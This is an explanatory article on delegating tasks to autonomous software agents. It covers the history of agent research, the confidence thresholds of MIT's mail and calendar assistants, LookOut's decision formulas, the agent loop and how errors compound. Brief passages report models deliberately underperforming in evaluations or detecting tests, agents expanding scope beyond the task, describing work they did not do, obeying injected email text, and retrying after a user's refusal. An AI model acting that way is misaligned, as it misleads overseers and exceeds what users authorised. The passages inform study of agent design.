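# Designing software agents: what goes wrong when tasks are delegated to autonomous software, and what helps

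## What a software agent is and what it means to delegate to one

A software agent is a computer program that receives a goal and then chooses and takes actions towards it on someone's behalf. People use software agents to sort mail, arrange meetings, search the web and write computer code. Delegating a task to an agent means giving it the authority to carry out the task and some discretion over how to do so.

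The idea of delegating tasks to software agents is decades old. Crowston and Malone's *Computational Agents to Support Cooperative Work* described programs that would handle messages for their owners in 1988, and around 1994 "agent" became a buzzword in the computing press. About five years later, Nwana and Ndumu's *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* compared the results with what researchers had promised. They had promised a personal travel assistant that would arrange a whole trip by dealing with airline and hotel software, but secretaries were still consulting human travel agents. Much of the difficulty was the preparation such programs required. Someone had to compile by hand the list of sources a program could consult, and any two programs had to share definitions of terms such as "journey leg". Today's agents run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of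 text to produce text in response to text, and can work from ordinary sentences and web pages. They need less preparation, but users know less about what they will do because a request in ordinary language leaves many details unspecified.

Take an assistant with access to a mail account. The inbox holds 4,000 messages, and the owner types "clear up my inbox".

### Agents, ordinary programs and direct manipulation

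An ordinary mail filter could do part of this job. It moves every message from a certain address into a certain folder, and the person who wrote the rule made every decision in advance. The mail-sorting agent in MIT's Information Lens system, one of Crowston and Malone's examples, worked in a similar way. Users wrote rules, and the program applied them to each arriving message, filing, forwarding or deleting it. Crowston and Malone called such agents semiautonomous because they ran without their owner's attention but followed rules the owner could always read and change. The assistant with the 4,000 messages has no rules for its owner to read and decides what counts as clutter while it works.

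There is some dispute about when a program counts as an agent. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed about ten definitions and found no general agreement. Their own definition requires a system to sense its surroundings and act on them over time, pursuing its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally change its later input and it does nothing between runs. A spell checker that runs on command also fails, but one that monitors typing and corrects errors as they occur might pass. A thermostat passes, and they accept this kind of result as a risk of defining the term at all.

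That definition is too broad for a discussion of delegation. "Agent" can mean simply one who acts, which is the sense they define. Delegation requires another sense, one who acts in another's place with permission, and it requires some choice of means, which a thermostat scarcely has. Still, their test identifies something that matters in the inbox. Once the assistant has archived a thousand messages, its next search returns different results, so an early mistake affects what it does later.

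The owner could also do the whole job by hand, dragging messages into folders. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman named this style direct manipulation in 1982. The user starts every action and sees its effect at once. Actions are rapid and reversible, the user selects things by pointing, and the system responds within a tenth of a second. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records two public debates about how far agents should replace this style. Shneiderman's case was that people who can see and predict what a system does are willing to take responsibility for the outcome. Pattie Maes, who built agents at MIT's Media Lab, replied that people have too much to keep track of and don't want to do some jobs at all. She would leave a car engine repair to a mechanic even if she had a perfect interface for doing it herself. She would not know exactly how the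 mechanic did it, but she did not mind giving up control over the details if the result was satisfactory and saved her time.

Maes also denied that the two styles compete, since an agent works through applications that its user still needs to operate. That seems right, partly because users have to correct an agent's errors. Someone who drags a message to the wrong folder sees the mistake and reverses it in seconds, but someone who has delegated the job finds the mistake later, perhaps after the agent has built on it, and then needs good manual controls to fix it. Shneiderman gave a small example. A colleague photographed the debate with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which focused on the poster behind the speakers, and when Shneiderman went through the slides he found that almost all the pictures were useless. He blamed himself for explaining too little, the colleague who used the camera,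 and perhaps the manufacturer, whose design gave poor feedback.

### Authority and discretion

In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish "close" delegation, in which the agent executes an action that the client has completely specified, from "open" delegation, in which the client specifies a result and the agent decides how to achieve it. An agent has discretion over a task when the client also delegates some decision about it. They argue that open delegation is often necessary because the right action depends on local and current facts that only the agent will encounter, so nobody could specify the task fully in advance. The inbox is an example, since its owner does not remember what is in it and so cannot specify what to do with each message.

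The instruction "Clear up my inbox" leaves open whether the assistant should delete, archive or sort messages, whether a two-year-old receipt is clutter, and whether other folders are included. It also leaves open whether the assistant may unsubscribe from newsletters or decline a stale invitation. The assistant will decide all of these somehow, most of them without telling anybody. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) observe in *Babysitting AI Agents* that short instructions hand over discretion as well as authority. They define a delegation failure as an agent's departure from the user's expectations about how to carry out the task.

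Filling such gaps well depends more on knowing the person than on general cleverness. In *Less Is More* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte compared the ideal agent to a well-trained butler, and remarked that when a good secretary falls ill, it would not help if the temporary agency sent Albert Einstein. Einstein would not know which of two correspondents named Anna is the user's sister. A more capable model makes better guesses from the mailbox, but the mailbox does not contain everything it needs.

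An agent can also do more than its user asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish levels of help. If the user wanted the newsletters archived and the assistant archives them, that is literal help. If it also unsubscribes from them, that is "overhelp", now called scope expansion, which means doing work outside the given task. If the user told it to delete messages and it archives them instead, because that also clears the inbox, that is "critical help", which achieves the result by a different plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi want agents to be capable of all of these, since clients often ask for something that does not serve them. But they acknowledge that the more intelligent and autonomous an agent is, the less likely its behaviour is to match what the client expected. They focus on conflicts that arise from the agent's willingness to help, even when it has understood the request.

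### The principal-agent problem

Economists have long studied the difficulty of relying on someone else to act. A principal, such as an employer, depends on an agent, such as an employee, who knows things the principal does not and may have interests of their own. The principal bears the cost of watching the agent, arranging incentives, or the agent's lapses. Crowston and Malone applied this theory to software and expected computers to lower these costs, because computers "have no inherent interests of their own" and so can share their principal's values more exactly. They added that making the match exact takes effort and will not always be worth it.

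The same gap in knowledge exists when the agent is software. After an hour's work, the assistant has processed 4,000 messages and the owner has read a two-line summary. To check the summary, the owner would have to go through the messages, which is the work they wanted to avoid. The cost of monitoring therefore remains too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that this cost can make a human the cheaper choice for tasks with grave consequences.

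The remedies that economists recommend for employees, such as pay, promotion and dismissal, do not carry over to software. Whether software has interests that diverge from its user's is less simple than it looked in 1988. Developers train a language model to score well on some measure of good behaviour, but the measure may not fully capture what they want, or the model may find ways to score well that defeat the measure's purpose. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed in evaluations or detected that they were being tested. Training can therefore produce diverging interests even in software that has no salary or career.

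Crowston and Malone warned of an older kind of divergence, unrelated to training, in which the person using an agent is not its principal. An employer may install an agent to control the staff, and it then serves the employer.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is the software that carries out the model's requests, keeps the record of the task and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes nearly the same one for Claude. The steps below apply it to the inbox, and a mistake is possible at each one.

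1. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the record so far. Mistakes here are mostly omissions. Perhaps nobody mentioned that the owner keeps tax receipts in the inbox on purpose.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as search for messages older than a year. The model may take an unpaid invoice for advertising, or choose to delete where archiving would have done.
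3. The harness checks the tool call against its permissions, then runs it, blocks it or asks the user. Loose permissions let a bad call through, and they may cover less than the user supposes. The sandbox in Codex, a set of limits on which files and networks a command can reach, applies only to Codex's own command tool; tools from other suppliers must bring their own safeguards.
4. The harness adds the result to the record. The result may mislead the model, as when a search returns the first hundred matches and the model treats them as all there are. An email may also contain text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection.
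5. The loop starts again with the longer record, and ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. The model can stop too early, or describe work that it did not do.

A refusal at the third step does not end the task. According to Anthropic, the model receives the refusal as the result of its call and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Another attempt is useful if the first approach was clumsy, but less welcome if the user refused because the aim was wrong.

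Nothing in the basic loop compares the assistant's final message with the state of the inbox, although developers can add a check. In Anthropic's worked example, the task itself includes one. Asked to fix failing tests in a program, the model runs the tests and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again. It reports success only after seeing all three pass. Clearing an inbox has no such test, because an empty inbox looks the same whether the assistant filed the right messages or the wrong ones.

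A long task can outgrow the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time, because the record grows with every pass through the loop. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on a single request. When the record nears the limit, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. It advises keeping lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. Otherwise, an assistant told to "clear up my inbox, but leave anything from my landlord" could respect the exception for the first thousand messages and not for the rest.

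### Why long tasks are harder

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, and the task succeeds only if every step does. The chance of success is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

If every step of a task must be right, an agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 50-step task just over 60% of the time. For a 100-step task, its chance of success falls to about 37%. To complete 99% of 50-step tasks, it could make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

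Real agents differ from this calculation in several ways, most importantly in that they can notice and repair their errors. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* describes a design for developers in which a failed tool call doesn't end the loop but returns an error to the model, which can recover or try an alternative. If an agent catches and fixes four of every five errors, its effective error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.2%, and the 50-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. But the agent needs some sign of an error to repair it. A search with a malformed date produces an error message, whereas deleting the wrong email produces a report of success. Noticing the error may also not help after an irreversible action, meaning one whose effects the user cannot undo or can undo only with great difficulty or expense.

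Errors also come in clusters. If the assistant takes "clear up" to mean "delete", every later step will be wrong, while a run that starts from the right reading may have no errors at all. For the same average error rate, clustering raises the share of flawless runs above 61% and makes the bad runs much worse. A single error also doesn't always ruin a task; one misfiled newsletter hardly matters. The 61% figure therefore illustrates how quickly small error rates add up rather than predicting how any particular agent will perform.

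### Over-delegation and its opposite

Over-delegation means giving an agent more authority, or less supervision, than is justified by its reliability and the harm its errors could cause. This depends on both the agent and the task, so the same agent can be safe with one permission and unsafe with another. If the assistant misjudges one message in a hundred, it will misjudge 40 of the 4,000. If it can only archive messages, the owner will occasionally lose a few minutes looking for one. But if it can delete them permanently, the owner may lose 40 wanted messages, one of which may be the only copy of a contract.

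Tomašev and colleagues similarly distinguish between drafting an email, which the user can discard, and sending it. They ask that the trust placed in an agent match its real capabilities. One way to do this is to withhold permission to delete. This applies the rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its current task requires.

The opposite fault is an agent that asks so often that it saves no work. At ten seconds each, answering a permission prompt (a question the system asks the user before it acts) for each of the 4,000 messages would take about eleven hours, and the owner could clear the inbox faster alone. Having to watch the agent constantly can also cancel out the time saved. In a post paraphrased by Mittal and colleagues, a user describes supervising most of an agent's actions, which strayed from the request so often that the process took several times longer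 than doing the task alone. Designers have looked for a middle ground since the MIT assistants of the early 1990s, which let users set the confidence level an agent needed to act without asking.

The ten cases ahead range from those assistants to the language-model agents of 2026, and they show designers and users missing that point in both directions. In some cases, the design was at fault. In others, the agent had more authority than its task required, worked with too little supervision, or did things that nobody had predicted. The coding agents are included because the gains that one company measured from delegating to them help explain why people keep delegating after the failures. Because the systems differ so much in age and construction, a precaution that helps in several of them is unlikely to depend on the peculiarities of any one system.

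## Calendar and mail assistants at MIT: letting the user set how sure the agent must be

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok built two assistants at MIT's Media Lab, one that sorted electronic mail and one that answered invitations to meetings. They modelled both on a newly hired secretary, who is of limited use in the first weeks and improves by working alongside one person. The agents started with almost no knowledge of their users. Each one recorded what its user did, predicted what the user would do next, and scored each prediction by how strongly past cases supported it. The user set the score a prediction needed before the agent could suggest an action, and a higher score it needed before the agent could act without asking.

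### Why the agents learned by watching

Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, rejected two existing ways of giving an agent its knowledge. One was to have users write rules, as in Malone and Lai's Oval system. This required too much of users, who had to notice that an agent would help, create one, write its rules in an abstract language and revise them whenever their work habits changed. Maes and Kozierok were designing for the growing number of people with no computer training, who were the least likely to do any of this.

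The other way was for engineers to supply the knowledge. UCEgo, an agent that helped people use the Unix operating system, drew on a large hand-built store of facts about Unix to volunteer information and correct misconceptions. Little of that work would carry over to an agent for another application. The knowledge was also fixed, so the agent could not correct its errors or adapt to one person's habits. Maes and Kozierok doubted that any such store could be complete, because people do not always behave rationally and organisations change.

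An agent that learns from its user avoids both kinds of labour, but only if the user's behaviour repeats itself and differs from other people's. Without repetition, there is nothing to learn. If everyone behaved the same way, an engineer could write the rules once for everybody and probably get better results. Routine mail meets both conditions, since one person files every message from a mailing list and another deletes them. Clearing out a neglected inbox of 4,000 messages does not meet the first, because its owner may do it only once in five years.

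### From stored cases to a prediction

Every time the user acted, the agent stored the action together with a description of the situation. The description was a list of features the programmers had chosen by hand. For mail, these included the sender, the recipients, keywords in the subject line and whether the user had already replied. The calendar agent used 32 features, which *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes as details of the meeting, any conflicting meetings, and the user's schedule for that day and week.

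When a new message or invitation arrived, the agent measured its distance from each stored situation by adding up the weighted differences between their features. Two values of a feature counted as close if they had usually led to the same action. A feature received a large weight if its value in the new situation had gone with one particular action in the past. For example, if the user had always filed messages from a certain mailing list, the sender counted heavily when another message came from that list, but a sender counted for little if the user had handled that person's messages in many different ways. The time needed to compute these statistics grew with the square of the number of stored situations, so the agent was designed to compute them at night or during the lunch break.

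The agent then took the five nearest cases and gave each action found among them a score, in which *d* is the distance of a case from the new situation:

score of an action = sum of 1/*d* over the cases in which the user took that action

Suppose a newsletter arrives. In the five nearest cases, the user filed four messages, at distances 2, 3, 4 and 5, and deleted one, at distance 6. Filing scores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 1.28, and deletion scores 1/6, or about 0.17, so the agent predicts that the user will file the newsletter.

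A group at Carnegie Mellon University was building a calendar assistant at the same time, using a decision tree and a neural network, which both condense past cases into a general pattern. Kozierok and Maes thought that keeping every case might give better predictions, because no information was lost, and that the extra computing time hardly mattered when an invitation could wait. Keeping the cases also gave the agent a simple way to explain its predictions, by showing the user the earlier messages most like the current one and what the user had done with them.

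### The confidence formula

The highest score picks out an action but does not show whether the evidence for it is any good. For that the agent computed a second number:

confidence = (1 − (*d*_predicted / *n*_predicted) / (*d*_other / *n*_other)) × *n*_total / *m*

*m* is the number of cases consulted, five. *d*_predicted is the distance to the nearest case in which the user took the predicted action, and *d*_other is the distance to the nearest case in which the user did something else. *n*_predicted and *n*_other count the cases of each kind among the five, leaving out any beyond a maximum distance, which was 12 for the calendar agent. The formula divides by *n*_other, so *n*_other apparently counts as 1 when there are no such cases. *n*_total is the sum of the two counts.

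For the newsletter, the nearest of four agreeing cases is at distance 2 and the one disagreeing case is at distance 6:

confidence = (1 − (2/4) / (6/1)) × 5/5 ≈ 0.92

The part in brackets compares the evidence for the prediction with the evidence against it. It approaches 1 when many nearby cases agree with the prediction and the few that disagree are distant. The last fraction lowers the confidence when the situation is unfamiliar. If only two of the five cases lay within the maximum distance, the fraction would be 2/5 and the confidence could not exceed 0.4.

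The result can also fall below zero, in which case the agent treats it as zero. Both papers print the condition for this the wrong way round. They give it as *d*_predicted/*n*_predicted < *d*_other/*n*_other, but the formula gives a negative number when the first ratio is greater. For example, the user might have filed two of the nearest five messages, both at distance 4, and deleted one, forwarded one and answered one, all at distance 5. Filing still has the highest score, 0.5 against 0.2 for each of the others. The confidence is 1 − (4/2) / (5/3), or −0.2, so the agent predicts filing with zero confidence. Maes and Kozierok observed that this usually happens when several different actions appear among the nearest cases.

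The agent computes its confidence from distances and counts, without checking how often earlier predictions at that level proved correct, so a confidence of 0.92 does not mean that it is right 92% of the time. The confidence also depends entirely on the chosen features. The mail features that Maes and Kozierok list do not include the body of the message, so a landlord's routine reminder and a notice to leave could look almost identical to the agent if they arrived under the same subject line. The agent might then be confident about both and wrong about the notice.

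### Two thresholds for each kind of action

The user set two confidence thresholds. If the agent's confidence in its predicted action was above the lower "tell-me" threshold, it suggested the action, and the user could accept it or do something else. If its confidence was above the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted without asking and added the action to a report the user could read at any time.

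Users could set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and Maes and Kozierok suggested higher do-it thresholds for actions that are harder to reverse. If the user sets the do-it threshold at 0.90 for filing and 0.99 for deleting, the agent files the newsletter at a confidence of 0.92. If the four agreeing cases had been deletions and the fifth a filing, the confidence would have been the same, but the agent would only have suggested deleting the message. With the disagreeing case still at distance 6, the agent would delete the message without asking only if there were an agreeing case within a distance of 0.24, meaning that the message was nearly identical to one the user had deleted before.

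As another safeguard, the calendar design allowed the user to let the agent answer invitations on its own only if the meeting was at least a certain time away. If the agent accepts a meeting by mistake, the user has time to notice and withdraw when it is three weeks away, but may not when it is that afternoon.

A threshold limits how weak the evidence for an action may be, but it does not limit the harm if the action is wrong. Kasbah, another Media Lab project, let users limit that harm. Its agents bought and sold second-hand goods, and Maes described instructing one to sell a music CD within two months, asking $12 at first and never going below $9. However badly the agent bargains, its owner loses at most the difference between $9 and what the CD was worth. A mail agent with a do-it threshold of 0.99 for deletion will rarely delete the wrong message, but when it does, the message may be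 an important one.

Choosing the numbers was work for the user. Ten kinds of action would need twenty thresholds, and a new user can't know whether 0.90 is strict or lax. Kozierok and Maes therefore planned to show each user a graph of the agent's past predictions, right and wrong, with the confidence of each. The user could then set the do-it threshold above most of the errors. Microsoft's LookOut later computed its threshold from the estimated benefits and drawbacks of acting. Claude Code instead asks the user for permission when an action comes up.

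### How the user corrected and taught the agent

The agent learned mainly by watching the user, but the user could also correct it. The agent counted an ignored suggestion as a correction, and the user could tell it, after reading its report, not to repeat an action. The agent added a case to its memory only after the user had approved the action. Otherwise, an unchecked mistake could have become an example for later actions.

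After a wrong prediction, the calendar agent showed its reasons and asked whether it had rated the importance of a person or topic wrongly. If it had predicted that the user would decline an invitation and the user accepted because of who was asking, it raised that person's rating. The size of the change depended on how far apart the predicted and actual responses were on a scale. The scale went from declining to asking for another time, then accepting, then moving an existing meeting to make room.

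The user could also teach the agent with invented examples. The user could drag a message that was blank except for a sender's name into a folder, and the mail agent would learn to file everything from that person there. Maes and Kozierok had not settled how much weight such an example should have against real cases, and an instruction meant as a firm rule could be treated as one example among many. When the agent's memory was full, it deleted the oldest example, which helped it keep up with changing habits but could remove the only record of something the user does once a year.

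### What the tests measured

Kozierok and Maes tested the calendar agent on simulated data so they could run several months of scheduling in a short time. They invented a research group with a professor, her director, three graduate students and three undergraduates, most of them based on real people. Each had a timetable, preferred meeting times and reasons to meet certain others. The researchers wrote a series of meeting requests, chose each person's replies to fit these details, and fed the requests and replies to the agents in order.

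They plotted the results for seven agents, leaving out each agent's first five predictions because these were essentially random. Errors became much rarer over time. Confidence in correct predictions began to rise, while confidence in wrong ones stayed low, and the thresholds depend on this difference. One agent did well despite its user's complex and unusual preferences, because that user avoided regular weekly meetings and so received many similar individual requests. The papers give no overall accuracy figure.

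The test shows that the method can learn a person's preferences when the person follows them. The simulated users could be inconsistent only in ways someone had specified, and Maes and Kozierok expected real people's quirks to slow the learning. The simulated users also could not set a threshold too low, stop reading the reports, or lose patience with the agent, so the test provides little evidence about whether the thresholds would lead people to delegate the right amount.

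Twice during the test the agents worked together to find a time for the whole group. They collected everyone's free times, and each agent rated the possible slots for its own user. The organiser's agent then weighted each person's preferences by how important the other participants considered that person:

convenience of a time = sum over participants of (preference for that time × total importance given by the others)

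The first meeting suited everybody. The second was less convenient for two people, but a manual check found no better time. However, two meetings are too few to reveal a quirk in the formula. Users rated colleagues from −100 to 100, with themselves at zero, so a junior student could receive a negative total. The formula as printed would then favour the times that student liked least. Each agent also had to send its user's ratings of colleagues to the organiser's agent, which a user who had asked only for calendar help might not have expected.

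Lashkari, Metral and Maes (1994), in *Collaborative Interface Agents*, then tested a mail agent on real mail. They connected it to Eudora, a commercial mail program, and used about 100 messages from each of two graduate students over three days. An agent that started with no experience needed about 40 examples, or a little over a day's mail, before it could consistently offer suggestions, even with a tell-me threshold of only 0.1, far below the level at which anyone would want it to act alone. It made several mistakes at the start, and several more near the end when the student's behaviour changed.

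The researchers also let the newcomer's agent consult the agent of the other student, who had been in the group longer. This raised its confidence in every correct suggestion. But advice from a colleague's agent is only useful where the colleagues have similar habits. Both students filed messages from a music mailing list, but the experienced student deleted personal messages after reading them and the newcomer kept them. The experiment measured the agent's confidence, not whether it saved either student time.

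### Shneiderman's objection and the 1997 debate

Ben Shneiderman, the advocate of direct manipulation, had argued by 1991 that a sophisticated, autonomous agent would leave its user feeling a loss of control and understanding. Maes and Kozierok agreed when the agent is fully capable from the start. They replied that an agent can develop its abilities gradually, which gives the user time to learn how it makes decisions and to hand over tasks one by one.

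The reply works best for frequent, familiar tasks. Someone who has watched an agent file forty newsletters correctly has good reason to let it file the next one, but has learned little about how it will handle a message from a lawyer. The confidence formula helps somewhat, because it lowers the confidence score when few stored cases resemble the new one. It helps less if the lawyer's message shares its features with routine mail.

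In a press release before the second of Shneiderman's two 1997 debates with Maes, ACM (1997), the computing society behind the conference, summed up his view that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment". Shneiderman showed a display of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland, plotted by age and by how long officials took to decide on their treatment. His team first took lines of points in the display for a bug in the program, but they were groups of young people arrested for drug possession in one county on the same day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person can see in a tenth of a second.

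Maes answered that they were working on different problems. His users were professionals with well-organised data, whereas hers had little training and used the World Wide Web, which she thought too disordered and changeable to display in that way. That answers the Maryland example fairly well, because an investigator who does not yet know what to look for cannot tell an agent what to find. It does not settle the case of mail, where the information is orderly enough to display but there is still too much of it.

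When a questioner asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she had deliberately chosen applications in which errors do little harm, such as recommending web pages, because it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Shneiderman pointed to evidence from cockpits and nuclear control rooms that operators who cannot predict an automatic system switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped. The two positions are compatible, and together they limit the conclusions that can be drawn from the MIT work. Mail and calendar agents can make both minor and serious errors, and in the MIT design the user had to separate them by setting the thresholds.

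They disagreed more sharply about responsibility. Shneiderman thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but did not see why the problem was specific to agents. Delegating deletions to an agent differs from deleting messages by hand, though, because the user chose a policy rather than each deletion, perhaps months ago, and may not know what that policy now permits. To take responsibility for it, the user needs a record of what the agent has done under it and time to read that record.

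By the end they had moved closer together. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table", like a car engine that adjusts itself while the driver's controls stay predictable. Maes said that her field had learned "the hard way" to attend to understanding and control, and that users must be able to bypass an agent. Her 1993 assistants had displayed a cartoon face that looked surprised when the user rejected a suggestion and gratified when they accepted one. She now agreed that the most successful agents were almost invisible. Shneiderman also called for studies of real users doing real tasks, but neither speaker presented one that compared the two styles.

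### What users need before they will delegate

Donald Norman, a psychologist who studied how people use machines, expected the main difficulties with agents to be social. His *How Might People Interact with Agents*, first published in 1994, points out that drivers took decades to accept the automatic choke and the automatic transmission. Norman thought much of the distrust of automation was justified, given how often large systems had failed. He believed people would need both a technical guarantee that the system was under control and the feeling that it was.

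For the second of these, Norman wanted users to be able to see what an agent had done for them, trace the sequence of its actions and undo any they did not want. The agent should also ask before doing anything expensive or unwelcome. A do-it threshold provides only part of this. Under the MIT scheme, an agent with strong enough evidence could take even such an action without asking, unless the user had set the threshold too high for any evidence to meet. Under Norman's rule, the agent would have to ask first, however strong the evidence. The rule is safer for rare, serious actions but more tiresome for common ones, so there is a case for using both the rule and a threshold.

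Norman also expected the right amount of reporting to change. New users would want to hear about every action, but would find complete reports annoying once they trusted the agent. He thought the full record should remain available, just as people like to be able to check their bank statements although they seldom find an error. That is a sensible default, but banks make few mistakes, whereas a learning agent makes new ones whenever its user's habits change, as the mail test showed. A user who stops reading the reports after a good first month will miss these new mistakes.

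Norman was sceptical about every proposed way of instructing agents, including having them watch their users. Scheduling and payments depend on other people's actions at other times and places, which the agent does not control, and even professional programmers find such tasks hard. He also worried that a human face or voice would lead people to expect human understanding. In remarks from the mid-1990s collected by Elon University, Maes doubted that anyone would ever build agents with common sense that understood why people do things, but her agents only needed to observe what people did.

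In *Polite Personal Agents*, Schiaffino and Amandi (2006) later argued that an agent's confidence does not determine what kind of help the user would prefer. In their example, a user is arranging a Saturday meeting with a colleague who never attends on Saturdays. An agent that is certain of this could warn the user, propose another day or do nothing. They surveyed 42 people, some of whom had built such agents while others knew only the assistants in Microsoft Office. Of these, 76% accepted interruptions only if the matter was important and relevant to them, and 14% did not want any. Sixty per cent could name situations in which they clearly preferred one kind of help to another. Schiaffino and Amandi therefore designed an agent that also learns from each user's reactions what kind of help the person wants in a given situation and whether it is worth an interruption.

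## Microsoft's LookOut and Office Assistant: when to act, ask or wait

Users of the MIT assistants had to choose their own thresholds, with little to guide them except the agent's past record. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research showed how to calculate a threshold from how much a right action helps the user and how much a wrong one harms them. His test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar software. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something because of it, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar.

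Two years earlier, Microsoft had released a much better-known helper, the Office Assistant, whose default character was an animated paperclip that people called Clippy. The Assistant grew out of research by the same group, but the shipped product used a cruder method to decide when to interrupt.

### From an email to a draft appointment

LookOut made its estimate with a linear support vector machine, a program that learns how much weight to give each feature of a text to best separate two groups of examples. Its first training set contained about 1,000 messages, 500 that called for the calendar and 500 that did not.

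Real mail is unlikely to split so evenly. If only one in ten of a user's messages called for the calendar, a classifier trained on an even split would give a probability of 0.9 to messages whose true probability was 0.5, unless someone corrected for the difference. But LookOut kept learning from its user's own mail, which could make its estimates more accurate. It stored a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar within a set time of reading it.

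When the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time. It interpreted dates relative to the day the message was written, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's message meant today. It then opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, which the user could edit before saving. Without LookOut, the user had to open the calendar, find the day and type in the time and subject.

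### The threshold for acting

The user either wants to schedule something or does not, and LookOut either acts or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number from zero to one that measures how good it is for the user. The values below are illustrative.

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens the calendar | 1.0 | 0.6 |
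| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

LookOut does not know which column it is in, so it weights the columns by *p*, the probability that the user wants to schedule:

expected utility of acting = *p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 0.6

expected utility of waiting = *p* × 0.4 + (1 − *p*) × 0.9

Acting rightly gains 0.6 over waiting (1.0 − 0.4), and acting wrongly loses 0.3 (0.9 − 0.6). The two expected utilities are equal when *p* × gain = (1 − *p*) × loss. Solving for *p* gives the threshold, which Horvitz called *p**:

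*p** = loss / (loss + gain) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 1/3

LookOut should open the calendar whenever the probability that the user wants it is above one third, even though it will often be wrong. At a probability of 0.5, the user doesn't want the calendar half the time, but opening it is still better than waiting by 0.15 on average.

An agent deciding whether to delete a file might gain the same 0.6 by removing clutter, but lose 51 by deleting a file the user needs. The loss can fall far outside the zero-to-one scale because *p** depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. The threshold becomes 51 / 51.6, or about 0.99. One wrong deletion cancels the benefit of 85 right ones, and an agent that deletes files when it is 95% sure loses about 2 per deletion on average. The same 95% would be ample for opening a calendar, so an agent with a single confidence threshold will be too cautious with some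 actions or too quick to take others. Maes and Kozierok had advised higher thresholds for actions that are harder to reverse, and the formula can be used to calculate them.

The threshold also depends on circumstances. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted calendar is worse for someone concentrating hard on another task, which raises *p**, and less of a nuisance on a large screen, which lowers it. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so *p** falls.

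### When to ask first

Asking is safer than acting if the user does not want the service, but slower if they do. Suppose a question reduces the value of the outcome to the user by 0.1, whatever the answer, and LookOut then does as they say. Compared with waiting, asking gains 0.5 if the user wants to schedule and loses 0.1 if not. Asking is therefore better than waiting when the probability that the user wants to schedule is above 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17.

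Asking has 0.1 less utility than acting at once if the user wants to schedule, and 0.2 more if not. Acting becomes better than asking when the probability that the user wants to schedule exceeds 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 0.67. LookOut should therefore wait below 0.17, ask between 0.17 and 0.67, and act above 0.67. Users could set the two thresholds directly or enter their own utilities, from which LookOut computed the thresholds.

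If the agent can ask the same question before a deletion, the lower threshold stays at 0.17 but the upper one rises to about 0.998, so the agent should ask before almost every deletion worth proposing. For the calendar, asking is the best choice at some probabilities only if the question lowers utility by less than 0.2. If it lowers utility by more, LookOut should choose between acting and waiting, because a question about a minor convenience is then worse than an occasional mistake.

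This calculation assumes that the user reads the question and answers it correctly, but people who see many such questions may approve them out of habit. The user may also know less than the agent, and someone who doesn't know what a system file does is a poor person to ask about deleting it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule that accounts for this difference in knowledge. The agent hands a decision to an expert only if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking.

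### Making wrong guesses cheap

Horvitz listed twelve principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the user or the software can take the next step. The most useful ones change the numbers in the formula. One is that an agent should be easy to dismiss. If the user ignored LookOut's question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer before doing so when the user was more likely to want the service. If easy dismissal reduces the harm of an unwanted calendar from 0.3 to 0.1, *p** falls from 0.33 to 0.14, and the agent can offer help more often without doing more harm.

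The same reasoning applies to the file. If the agent moves it to a folder from which the user can restore it, and the loss from a mistake then falls from 51 to 0.3, the threshold drops from 0.99 back to one third. Designers can usually make an action reversible more easily than they can make an agent 99% accurate.

Good manual controls, by contrast, raise the threshold, because acting on a guess gains less when the user can start the agent almost as quickly. LookOut's icon was always on the screen, so users could start it with a click if it had failed to help. If this reduces the gain from acting automatically from 0.6 to 0.2, *p** rises to 0.6.

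Horvitz also wanted agents to do less, but correctly, when they were unsure. If LookOut could not identify the day and time of a meeting, it showed the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Showing the right week still saved the user a few steps, and it avoided guessing a day that the user might have to notice was wrong and correct.

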